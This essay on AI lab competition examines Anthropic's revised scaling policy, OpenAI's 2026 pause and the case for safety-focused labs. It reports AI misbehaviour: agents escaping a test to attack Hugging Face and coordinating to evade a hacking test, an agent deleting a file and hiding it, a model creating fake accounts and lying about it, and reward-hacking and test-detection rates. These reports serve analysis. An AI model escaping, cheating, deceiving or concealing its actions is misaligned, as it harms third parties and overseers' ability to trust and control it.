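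Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post published with the new policy. The company had found it unexpectedly hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a large laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the planned safeguards were probably beyond what any single company could achieve. For example, the post cites a RAND report which found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

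The policy puts more weight on competition. In it, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who made the same point to *TIME*, and Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Yet Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment in anticipation of competitive pressure that had not yet forced it to choose.

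Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, gave his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thought that Anthropic might soon build models that would have required protection against state-backed attackers under the old policy, and that the only realistic ways to provide it in time were to pause, potentially for years, or to restrict the company's work so much that the effect would be similar. He did not think either would be a good idea for Anthropic "on the merits". He also thought the old requirements were harming the company's risk assessments.

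Some of these reasons have nothing to do with rivals. A company with no rivals would also struggle to interpret ambiguous tests, and would probably have rewritten parts of the policy. But it would have had no reason to separate its own plans from recommendations for other companies. Karnofsky's judgement about a long pause also assumed that Anthropic would pause alone.

By its own account, Anthropic is less willing to delay development when it has close competitors. In an appendix to its new policy, it promises to delay if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon match its most capable model, for as long as it needs to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leading team can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is.

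In the appendix, Anthropic also promises that if every rival with a comparable model has strong safeguards, it will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary. A player in an assurance game would reason the same way. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either condition applies, which makes both promises hard for outsiders to enforce.

Critics who replied to Karnofsky's post felt that Anthropic had broken its word. One wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". Others argued that a company has not really made a commitment if it can change the rule whenever it becomes burdensome. Karnofsky answered that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. METR, which had worked with him on the idea, had also suggested in its 2023 proposal that companies leave themselves an exception in case rivals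 rushed ahead.

The critics have the better case about what outsiders could reasonably have believed, because people who read only Anthropic's policy can't be held to an exception in METR's proposal. Mowshowitz takes a middle position in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but he prefers an open reversal to a quiet breach later.

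The old policy did have some good effects, and competition may have helped to spread them. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. They might have done so anyway, but this kind of imitation is what people mean by a race to the top. Karnofsky also believes that the policy led Anthropic to build stronger filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons than it otherwise would have. Anthropic introduced those safeguards alone, in May 2025, at what it calls a reasonable cost. Its record suggests that a company under competitive pressure will still take precautions when the cost is manageable, but will become reluctant when a precaution could make it fall behind its rivals.

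### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test attacked Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, looking for a way to get past a common hacking test.

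In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) notes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that a group of agents with similar goals and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe.

The incident shows that a leading lab's safeguards were inadequate, but it is much harder to show that competition was the reason. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not monitored every training and testing run in which models used tools. The wider monitoring it has since introduced adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, an increase that a company racing its competitors has a strong reason to avoid.

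But a company without rivals would also want to save a fifth of its computing power, and OpenAI may simply have misjudged which runs were dangerous. Anthropic later found that its own models had breached real systems during tests, and Meta reported a similar problem. These failures could mean that the companies were all under the same pressure to hurry, or that they all underestimated what their models could do. To blame competition specifically, one would want evidence that managers at OpenAI rejected a proposal for better containment because of the delay.

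### OpenAI's pause

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Its Preparedness Framework therefore required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the slowdown as possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

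Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards. OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and many other research jobs remained paused until it could move them to more secure systems. The company said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

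OpenAI's framework led it to slow down, which is evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which no firm can risk slowing down alone. It also tests what Karnofsky wrote in February, that he did not believe any frontier company would slow development significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. In Astra's case, however, the slowdown was brief. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the delay.

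Without rivals, OpenAI would have had at least as much reason to pause, and might have paused for longer. It also had selfish reasons to pause that competition does not remove. Its agents had breached its own internal systems as well as Hugging Face's, so better containment protected its research and models. A second attack on another company could have brought lawsuits and stricter regulation. The pause therefore shows that OpenAI will give up some speed when a danger is recent, public and partly a threat to itself. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would do the same for a danger that fell entirely on other people and had not yet caused harm.

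Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, did not follow. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic says that its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. It may have been right, but it had recently found breaches by its own models. OpenAI's visible restraint did not quickly lead its closest rival to show the same restraint, although the more hopeful race models suggest it could. Anthropic became more willing to slow down the following month, when Amodei called for companies to jointly limit the speed of progress. The only step he committed Anthropic to take alone was to admit outside evaluators, which need not slow it down.

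Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in the old version. Anthropic had likewise rewritten its policy shortly before it expected the strictest requirements to apply. OpenAI says it is tightening its standards, while Anthropic openly gave up a promise. But in both cases, the company that has to obey the rules can also revise them just as they begin to apply.

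### Models held back from release

Labs can also delay or limit the release of a model they have already built. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking measures such as giving models to selected partners first and slowing some releases.

Competition would normally favour selling a finished model to everyone at once, so it doesn't explain these measures well. But the measures may reduce a company's profit less than they seem to. Selected partners can find faults before the wider public does, and customers have little use for an agent that goes beyond its instructions, so a company that cared only about profit might do the same. A harder test of whether a company puts safety ahead of profit would be a model that customers loved but that posed a hidden danger to outsiders, if the company would have no replacement for a year.

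AI companies keep some of their models for internal use. The Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI announced in September came from an unreleased model that Axios described as more powerful than GPT-6 Astra. A company may keep such a model internal because it is unfinished or too expensive to offer to customers, and these reasons would apply even if the company had no competitors.

A lab that keeps a model off the market for safety reasons shows real restraint, because it gives up revenue. But it can still compete by using the model to write code, run experiments and build its successor, and it may get further ahead this way than by selling access. Stopping the training of stronger models would be a much greater sacrifice, because the lab would give up progress as well as sales. A company that fears the technology will not necessarily go that far. In a post that Axios quoted in September, Evan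 Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The plan that Amodei published the same month would still let training continue. Of the decisions described here, OpenAI's hold on its largest planned training run came closest to a stop, and OpenAI presented it as a delay to gather more evidence of alignment.

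## The case for and against founding a safety-focused lab

Several of the companies racing to build AGI were founded by people who thought advanced AI could be catastrophic and distrusted those already building it. They started their own labs to do the work more carefully. A safety-focused lab's stated purpose is to make advanced AI safe, though it may also build it. If the lab succeeds, a more careful company may end up controlling the technology. But founding it also gives every existing company another competitor.

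### Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and LawZero

Anthropic trains frontier models and sells them. Its founders wanted to study the most capable systems and influence the industry from within.

When Safe Superintelligence started in 2024, it planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. A lab with no products has no launch dates to meet, but it also has little influence on other companies because they can't see what it is doing.

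The frontier labs mostly build agents, which take actions to achieve goals. Yoshua Bengio, who founded the non-profit LawZero, instead wants to build what he calls a Scientist AI, which would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. Such a system could check an agent's plans and block any that seemed too likely to cause harm. LawZero is not trying to reach AGI first, so someone who thinks Anthropic has made the race worse can consistently support LawZero.

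### Which lab each one was meant to correct

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010, when few people said openly that they were working on AGI. Their main aim was to build general intelligence, and they had no earlier lab whose mistakes they could try to fix. But in a 2011 interview, Legg already ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century. Google bought the company in 2014, reportedly after agreeing to set up an ethics board.

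OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. That December, OpenAI's founding announcement promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also said the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

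Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to form their company in 2021 (Huamani, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a major reason the company exists is that safety research needed an institution that would both work with large models and prioritise safety. The founders evidently did not think OpenAI met both requirements.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, took part in the board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023, left the following year and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. In their founding statement, he and his co-founders promised to protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure, which critics by then commonly complained was affecting OpenAI. They also promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Bengio started LawZero in 2025 in response to the whole industry's enthusiasm for AI agents, rather than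 to one company.

This history should make any founder cautious. OpenAI's founders believed they would be more responsible than Google, but within six years some of their senior staff had left, believing they could develop AI more responsibly elsewhere.

### The argument for entering the race

Altman's email to Musk already contained the beginning of the argument that Anthropic's leaders later developed. It runs roughly as follows.

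1. Someone will build AGI whether or not the careful lab exists.
2. The size of the danger depends on who builds it and how.
3. The most useful safety research needs frontier models.
4. A careful lab that succeeds will lead its rivals to become more careful.
5. These benefits outweigh the harm of adding a competitor.

The case for founding a safety-focused lab might hold even if safety research didn't need frontier models, or if rivals copied nothing from the lab, because the remaining benefits might be large enough. It fails if the harm from adding another competitor outweighs all the benefits combined.

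### Will someone build AGI anyway?

Jacob Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September 2026, he announced he was leaving the industry. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon thought OpenAI staff had not really absorbed what was at stake. He said people at Anthropic understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

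According to Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员辞职，警告AI竞赛正“拿全人类的命下注”* (2026), Coxon joined Anthropic because it took safety more seriously. He now argues that a private company should not decide in its internal chat whether to start training a superintelligence.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here". In the same post, he put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, added that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

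Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about the danger, yet Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. They presumably disagree about whether a worried researcher does more good inside a lab or outside it. Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate to the pressure the labs were under, but, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, he never called it fake.

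His resignation is not strong evidence that Anthropic is careless. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that racing would eventually force it to. He had also been there for only four months. His sincerity is easier to believe because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. (He still holds shares in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI too.)

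Coxon asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Every lab can use that excuse, and each lab that does makes it truer for the others. In 2015, it was much less certain than it is now that someone would try to build AGI, partly because few organisations were trying and OpenAI had not yet been founded.

The usual reply is that another country would carry on even if every American lab stopped. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day Coxon resigned that the United States could not pause because China would not (Axios). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also considers a halt infeasible, and undesirable because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

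Even if the founders of a safety-focused lab are right that AGI will be built with or without them, their lab may affect when it arrives. If AGI would arrive in 2035 without the lab and in 2032 with it, founding the lab would give safety researchers three fewer years to work. The claim that AGI is coming anyway is therefore a weaker justification for founding a lab than it seems.

The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that the most dangerous work has to happen at all. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the worry is about one narrow type of system, an agent with hacking tools and few safety checks that runs for days without supervision. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could stop developing such agents with almost no effect on their revenue. That seems too optimistic, since customers want agents that can work longer, and the skills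 needed to find and repair security flaws also help hackers. But he is right that a lab could refuse some kinds of work without leaving the industry.

### Does it matter who builds it?

Amodei thinks the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed.

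Some evidence for this comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tested how often current models cheated in cybersecurity exercises. According to The Decoder, the institute concluded that cheating depended substantially on training techniques, including alignment training, and not only on how capable the model was. If so, two developers could build equally capable systems that behave quite differently.

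This is less clearly true of superintelligence. In its 2023 post, Anthropic considered three possibilities. Alignment might be fairly easy, in which case existing methods would largely work and Anthropic's choices would matter much less. It might be hard but achievable with enough effort. Or it might be essentially impossible, in which case nobody should build very advanced AI. A careful developer has a large advantage only in the second case.

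The following table shows how much this matters, using invented numbers.

| Alignment turns out to be | Chance of this case | Disaster risk with a careful lab | Disaster risk with other labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 45% | 1% | 1% |
| Hard but achievable | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Nearly impossible | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| **Overall** | | **about 10%** | **about 20%** |

The two totals differ only because of the middle row. If a pessimist swapped the chances of the first and last cases, the careful lab would still have a 10-point advantage, but the overall risks would become about 46% and 56%. Someone who believed those figures would have a much stronger reason to stop AGI development than to help a careful lab win.

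Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence makes it harder to assume that a careful lab would be much safer once its models reached that level, though it does not show that alignment is impossible.

Anthropic said in 2023 that if alignment proved impossible, its role would be to gather the evidence and raise the alarm. But people may discount an alarm from a company that keeps building. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but notes that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Even Coxon, who had given up his Anthropic shares, felt he had to tell readers that the warnings were not a marketing stunt.

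### Does safety research need frontier models?

Anthropic gave several reasons in its 2023 post for studying the largest models. The most serious problems might appear only in systems near the human level. Some safety methods also work only on large models. In constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, which a weak model cannot do well. Researchers also need to see how safety changes as models grow. And if large models are dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from studying them.

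These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but access does not always require owning the lab. The UK AI Security Institute tests models from both OpenAI and Anthropic without training a competing model. However, outside researchers normally need a company's permission, and they cannot redesign its training process when they find a problem.

Timing is another difficulty for Anthropic's argument. In September 2026, Amodei said he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to show much deception or to act coherently as agents. He compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This supports the claim that researchers need powerful models, but it also suggests that Anthropic's presence near the frontier in 2023 brought fewer safety benefits than the company's post had led readers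 to expect.

Anthropic could reply that it had to be near the frontier in 2023 to be there in 2026, because a lab cannot assemble the staff, chips and experience quickly. This is plausible, but it means Anthropic added competitive pressure from the start in exchange for research that would mostly become useful later.

Safety research can also speed up the race directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Safety researchers did much to develop the method, and it helped turn language models into assistants that people would pay for. Anthropic acknowledged in its post that people in AI safety dispute whether RLHF was "really" safety research. The company believes it was, because later safety methods built on it. Both sides may be right, since a technique that improves a model's behavior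 can also make it more profitable.

### The race to the top

Amodei hopes that competition can also lead companies to raise their safety standards, because customers, staff or regulators reward them for doing so. He calls this a "race to the top", by which he does not mean a rush to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

He describes several ways this could happen. Competitors can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. When Anthropic publishes detailed risk analyses, governments and the public may learn what to demand of other companies. Responsible practices can also attract talented people, which gives competitors a reason to adopt those practices too.

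When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

In *Anthropic*, the software designer Andy Matuschak found the 2023 post unpersuasive because it did not explain why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. He also complained that it ignored the strong incentives Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all have to accelerate. Competition for staff gives rivals a reason to pay attention, but it does much less to answer his point about incentives, because employees who own shares also benefit when their company moves faster.

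Amodei's account is hard for outsiders to check because he does not name the practices or the companies that copied them. Job candidates can also reward companies only for practices they know about, so a company can announce a popular policy on publishing safety research and still rush the checks on a model it uses internally.

A safety-focused lab's influence can also weaken its rivals' commitments. If rivals adopt a promise because Anthropic made it, they have less reason to keep it after Anthropic drops it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its commitment to pause.

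Amodei thinks a careful company has more influence over its rivals if it is in the lead, but he admits that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic gains influence this way, it gives its competitors more reason to hurry.

### When does a new lab reduce the risk?

A simple calculation shows what the founders of a lab need to believe. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% if one of the existing labs wins the race and 10% if the new lab wins, as in the table above. Suppose also that the new lab has a 30% chance of winning. Without it, the risk is 20%. With it, the risk is

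0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 14% + 3% = 17%.

The new lab therefore saves 3 percentage points. This assumes that its arrival changes nothing except who wins. If its arrival also makes everyone hurry, founding it helps only if the extra haste raises the overall risk by less than 3 points. For example, if haste adds 4 points to the risk from every lab, including the new one, the total is

0.7 × 24% + 0.3 × 14% = 16.8% + 4.2% = 21%.

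The world is then slightly worse off, even though the new lab is still much safer than the others.

In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, adding a third bitter rival raises the risk by about 17 percentage points, while adding a sixth raises it by about 3. These figures suggest that a new lab may do more harm when it joins a small field than a crowded one, though they are not forecasts.

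The benefit also depends on which lab the new one displaces. Suppose two existing labs are equally likely to win, a fairly careful one with a 12% risk and a careless one with a 28% risk. The average is still 20%. If the new lab's 30% chance of winning comes entirely from the careless lab's share, the risk falls by 5.4 percentage points. If it comes entirely from the careful lab's share, the risk falls by only 0.6 points, and a little extra haste would cancel the benefit.

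When worried researchers leave a lab to start a better one, the lab they leave may become less careful. This concern is realistic, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. If such a departure raised the existing labs' risk from 20% to 22%, almost half of the 3-point benefit would disappear (0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points).

A race to the top would have the opposite effect. If the existing labs copied enough safety practices to lower their own risk from 20% to 15%, the total would be

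0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 10% = 10.5% + 3% = 13.5%.

Copying would then account for 3.5 points of the improvement, more than the new lab's chance of winning would contribute. Copying would still help if the new lab never won, which is why Anthropic's case depends so heavily on whether rivals follow its example.

The calculation is different for the other two labs. Safe Superintelligence originally planned to work in private and publish little. A lab like that gives rivals little to copy, so nearly all of its benefit has to come from winning. With a 5% chance of winning and the same risks as before, it would reduce the risk by only half a percentage point. But it might also cause less haste, because competitors cannot react to progress they do not know about.

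LawZero is not trying to win the race to AGI and has almost no chance of doing so. It can help only if other developers use its ideas, but it also adds little competitive pressure. If its work lowered the risk posed by existing labs from 20% to 19%, it would do more good than the secretive lab in the example.

A more technical worry about LawZero is that someone might turn its system into an agent. As Newport explains, an ordinary program can do this by repeatedly prompting a language model for the next step and carrying it out. A Scientist AI with no goals might therefore be safe while LawZero controls it but less safe if someone else does.

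All of this assumes, as Armstrong and colleagues' model does, that only the winner can cause a disaster. If labs that are behind can cause one too, the benefit of founding another lab is smaller.

### Is the careful lab's AI better behaved?

Nobody can measure the 10% and 20% in the calculation, because no AI catastrophe has happened. But researchers can compare how the labs' current models behave.

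The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, includes one of the broadest comparisons. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The reward hacking test has 25 scenarios, and some of the models had these rates:

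| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

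Anthropic's newest models cheat less than those of most competitors, as its supporters would expect, but more than those of OpenAI, the company its founders left. The difference between the two is uncertain, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Even so, the results do not support the idea that Anthropic's models are safer than OpenAI's in this respect.

A lab's founding purpose also seems to be a poor guide to its results. Musk started xAI in 2023 with the safety argument that a sufficiently curious AI would want to preserve humanity, but the company's Grok 4.7 model cheated in about half of its runs.

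Results vary widely between models from the same developer. The rate fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, a larger change than the gap between the two companies' best models. Google's results range from 8.0% to 62.8%. This fits the UK institute's finding that training techniques matter. But it also suggests that a developer can improve quickly when it wants to, in which case a careful lab's advantage may not last.

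The ranking also depends on what the testers measure. Two Gemini 4 models did best on Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the Claude models were close behind (Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026)). But GPT-6.2 Astra failed less often than Gemini 4 Neon in the tracker's tests of how easily attackers can get help with chemical weapons (1.4% against 5.7%) and biological weapons (2.9% against 6.2%).

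Anthropic's models have done somewhat better on other tests of cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four developers, and a Claude model had the lowest rate, 0%. In the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, Claude 4.7 Opus cheated in 9.1% of runs and three GPT-5 models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Each model had 475 runs, so chance could easily explain the smallest gap between Claude and a GPT-5 model, but probably not the largest.

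But MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a METR report in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one test. Semafor reports that the UK institute singled out Claude Mythos for deceiving real people. The model wrote malicious code, created fake accounts to urge a developer to accept it, and then claimed it had made an innocent mistake. The testers had asked it to carry out a cyberattack, but Anthropic's own rules say Claude should basically never lie.

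Even a perfect test of cheating would be weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. A model might behave well on a storage task and badly when it has a chance to escape human control, or it might behave well only because it has detected the test. Coxon told Axios that models now routinely detect when they are being tested. Public comparisons also leave out the more powerful models that labs keep for internal use. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy.

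On this evidence, the difference between the best-behaved and worst-behaved models is large, but Anthropic is not clearly ahead of OpenAI. A lab might reduce the risk considerably by taking the lead from a developer with a much worse record, but if their records were similar, the benefit would be too small to offset much of the harm from extra competition.

### What rivals copied, and what Anthropic sped up

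The best-documented example of a race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks to OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Anthropic's first policy in 2023. Anthropic's share of the credit is unclear, because governments were also pressuring the companies and METR was promoting the same idea. OpenAI's framework led it to slow down in August 2026, but only after its models had attacked another company, so the benefit of Anthropic's example is uncertain in that case too.

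The evidence that Anthropic sped up the race starts with work its founders did before the company existed. According to Anthropic's 2023 post, several of them developed scaling laws at OpenAI in 2019, showing that larger models and more data brought predictable gains. Members of the same team then led the work on GPT-3. Their discoveries gave companies a strong reason to spend more on computing, but they are part of OpenAI's record rather than that of Anthropic, which was founded to correct OpenAI's approach.

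Anthropic tried at first to avoid accelerating the field. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to offer Claude to customers only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also generally does not publish research whose main purpose is to make models more capable.

Holding Claude back did not prevent a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. In 2023, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's leaders had hurried the launch partly because they had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If this is right, Anthropic added to the pressure before it released a product. A new lab cannot entirely avoid this effect by delaying its products, because rivals respond to what they think it might do.

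By 2026, Anthropic was no longer holding back in the same way. Karpf describes it as winning the race and "beating OpenAI at its own game". Its success makes a 30% chance of winning look reasonable, though few people would have thought so when it started. But it also makes the downsides of competition harder to dismiss. OpenAI has to match Claude to keep its customers, and Coxon said people at Anthropic were sometimes excessively paranoid about OpenAI.

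Still, the harm in this calculation is only the progress toward AGI that would have come later without Anthropic. Without the company, many of its researchers would probably have stayed at OpenAI or joined Google, and some of its investors' money would have gone to those companies. They might have developed similar models nearly as soon. The delay could have been anything from a few weeks to several years. It is unlikely to have been zero, because coding tools improve faster when two strong companies compete for the same customers.

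## Whether a safety mission survives commercial funding

The case for founding a careful lab depends on the lab staying careful. If it starts to behave like its rivals once it has raised enough money to compete with them, its founders have only added another competitor. Several labs have tried to prevent this with safeguards meant to outlast their founders' good intentions. How well a safeguard works depends largely on who can enforce it when pursuing the mission would cost the company money.

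| Device | What it is meant to do | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit control | Lets a charity's board choose the company's directors | The charity's board, and the state attorneys general who supervise charities |
| Profit cap | Sends returns above a fixed multiple to the charity | The charity, under its agreement with investors |
| Public benefit status | Makes directors weigh a public purpose alongside profit | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
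| Trust that elects directors | Gives people with no shares the choice of most directors | The trustees, though others may be able to change the trust |
| Stop-and-assist promise | Takes the lab out of the race if a safer project is about to succeed | Nobody outside the lab |

### What public benefit status requires

Delaware law lets the directors of a public benefit corporation decide how to weigh profit against its stated purpose. A court will generally accept an informed decision by directors who have no personal interest in it, unless no sensible person would have approved it. The people the company is supposed to benefit cannot sue over how the directors weigh the two.

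Shareholders can sue Anthropic's directors over the company's mission if they own enough shares. In a private company they need 2% of the shares, which would have been worth about $19 billion at the $965 billion valuation Anthropic announced in May 2026. In a listed company they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $83 investors paid in Anthropic's share offering, $2 million worth is about 24,000 shares. Listing therefore made it much easier for shareholders to sue. But the directors have a duty to consider both profit and the mission, so a shareholder could equally complain that they had cared too much about humanity and too little about profit.

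Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* concedes that becoming a public benefit corporation was not enough. That legal form gives directors "legal latitude" to consider the public, but does not make them directly accountable to the public for how they use it.

### How a 100-fold cap divides the money

OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 and left its non-profit in control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

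Suppose investors put in $100 million in total and nobody else has a claim on the proceeds. (The numbers are invented.) Their cap is

100 × $100 million = $10 billion.

If the company pays out $8 billion, the investors get all of it. If it pays out $40 billion, the investors get $10 billion and the non-profit gets the other $30 billion. If AGI brings in $1 trillion, the investors' share is 1%.

A cap on investors' returns can also make them more cautious. Suppose a careful plan is certain to pay $10 billion, while a hasty one has a 50% chance of paying $40 billion and otherwise pays nothing. Without a cap, the hasty plan is worth more, at $20 billion on average. If returns are capped at $10 billion, the hasty plan is worth only $5 billion on average to investors, so they should prefer the careful one.

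But if every payout in the example were a tenth as large, neither plan would reach the cap, and the investors would prefer haste as much as any other shareholders. A 100-fold cap is so high that it affects decisions only when the company is close to enormous success. OpenAI later agreed to lower multiples, with Microsoft limited to 20 times its 2019 investment and six times its later ones. But Microsoft's limits were due to rise every year, which would make them less effective just as the company approached the profits they were meant to limit.

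### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

After selling their company to Google, DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for its independence because they thought a single corporation should not control a very powerful AI. The separate legal structures they sought included one modelled on a non-profit. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, and the combined unit now builds the Gemini models that Google sells.

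DeepMind had little to bargain with. It lost £477 million in 2019 and relied on Google's money and computers. Its founders could threaten to leave, but Google already owned what they had built. Google may also have had good reasons to refuse, since it was being asked to pay for research it would no longer control. Still, founders who want such a concession have a much better chance of getting it before they take an investor's money.

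### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal power that DeepMind's founders lacked. On 17 November 2023, it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, a decision on which investors had no vote. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman was back by 22 November, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

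OpenAI's non-profit board could dismiss the chief executive, but it could not make the staff stay or replace the computing power that Microsoft supplied. If the employees had left, the non-profit would have controlled a company with almost no staff.

The evidence is mixed on whether safety lost to profit in this case. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also gave their staff almost no explanation. They might have kept more employees on their side if they had prepared their case and could point to a specific danger. The episode does show that a lab's employees and the company that supplies its computers can defeat its board without any formal authority over it.

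### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

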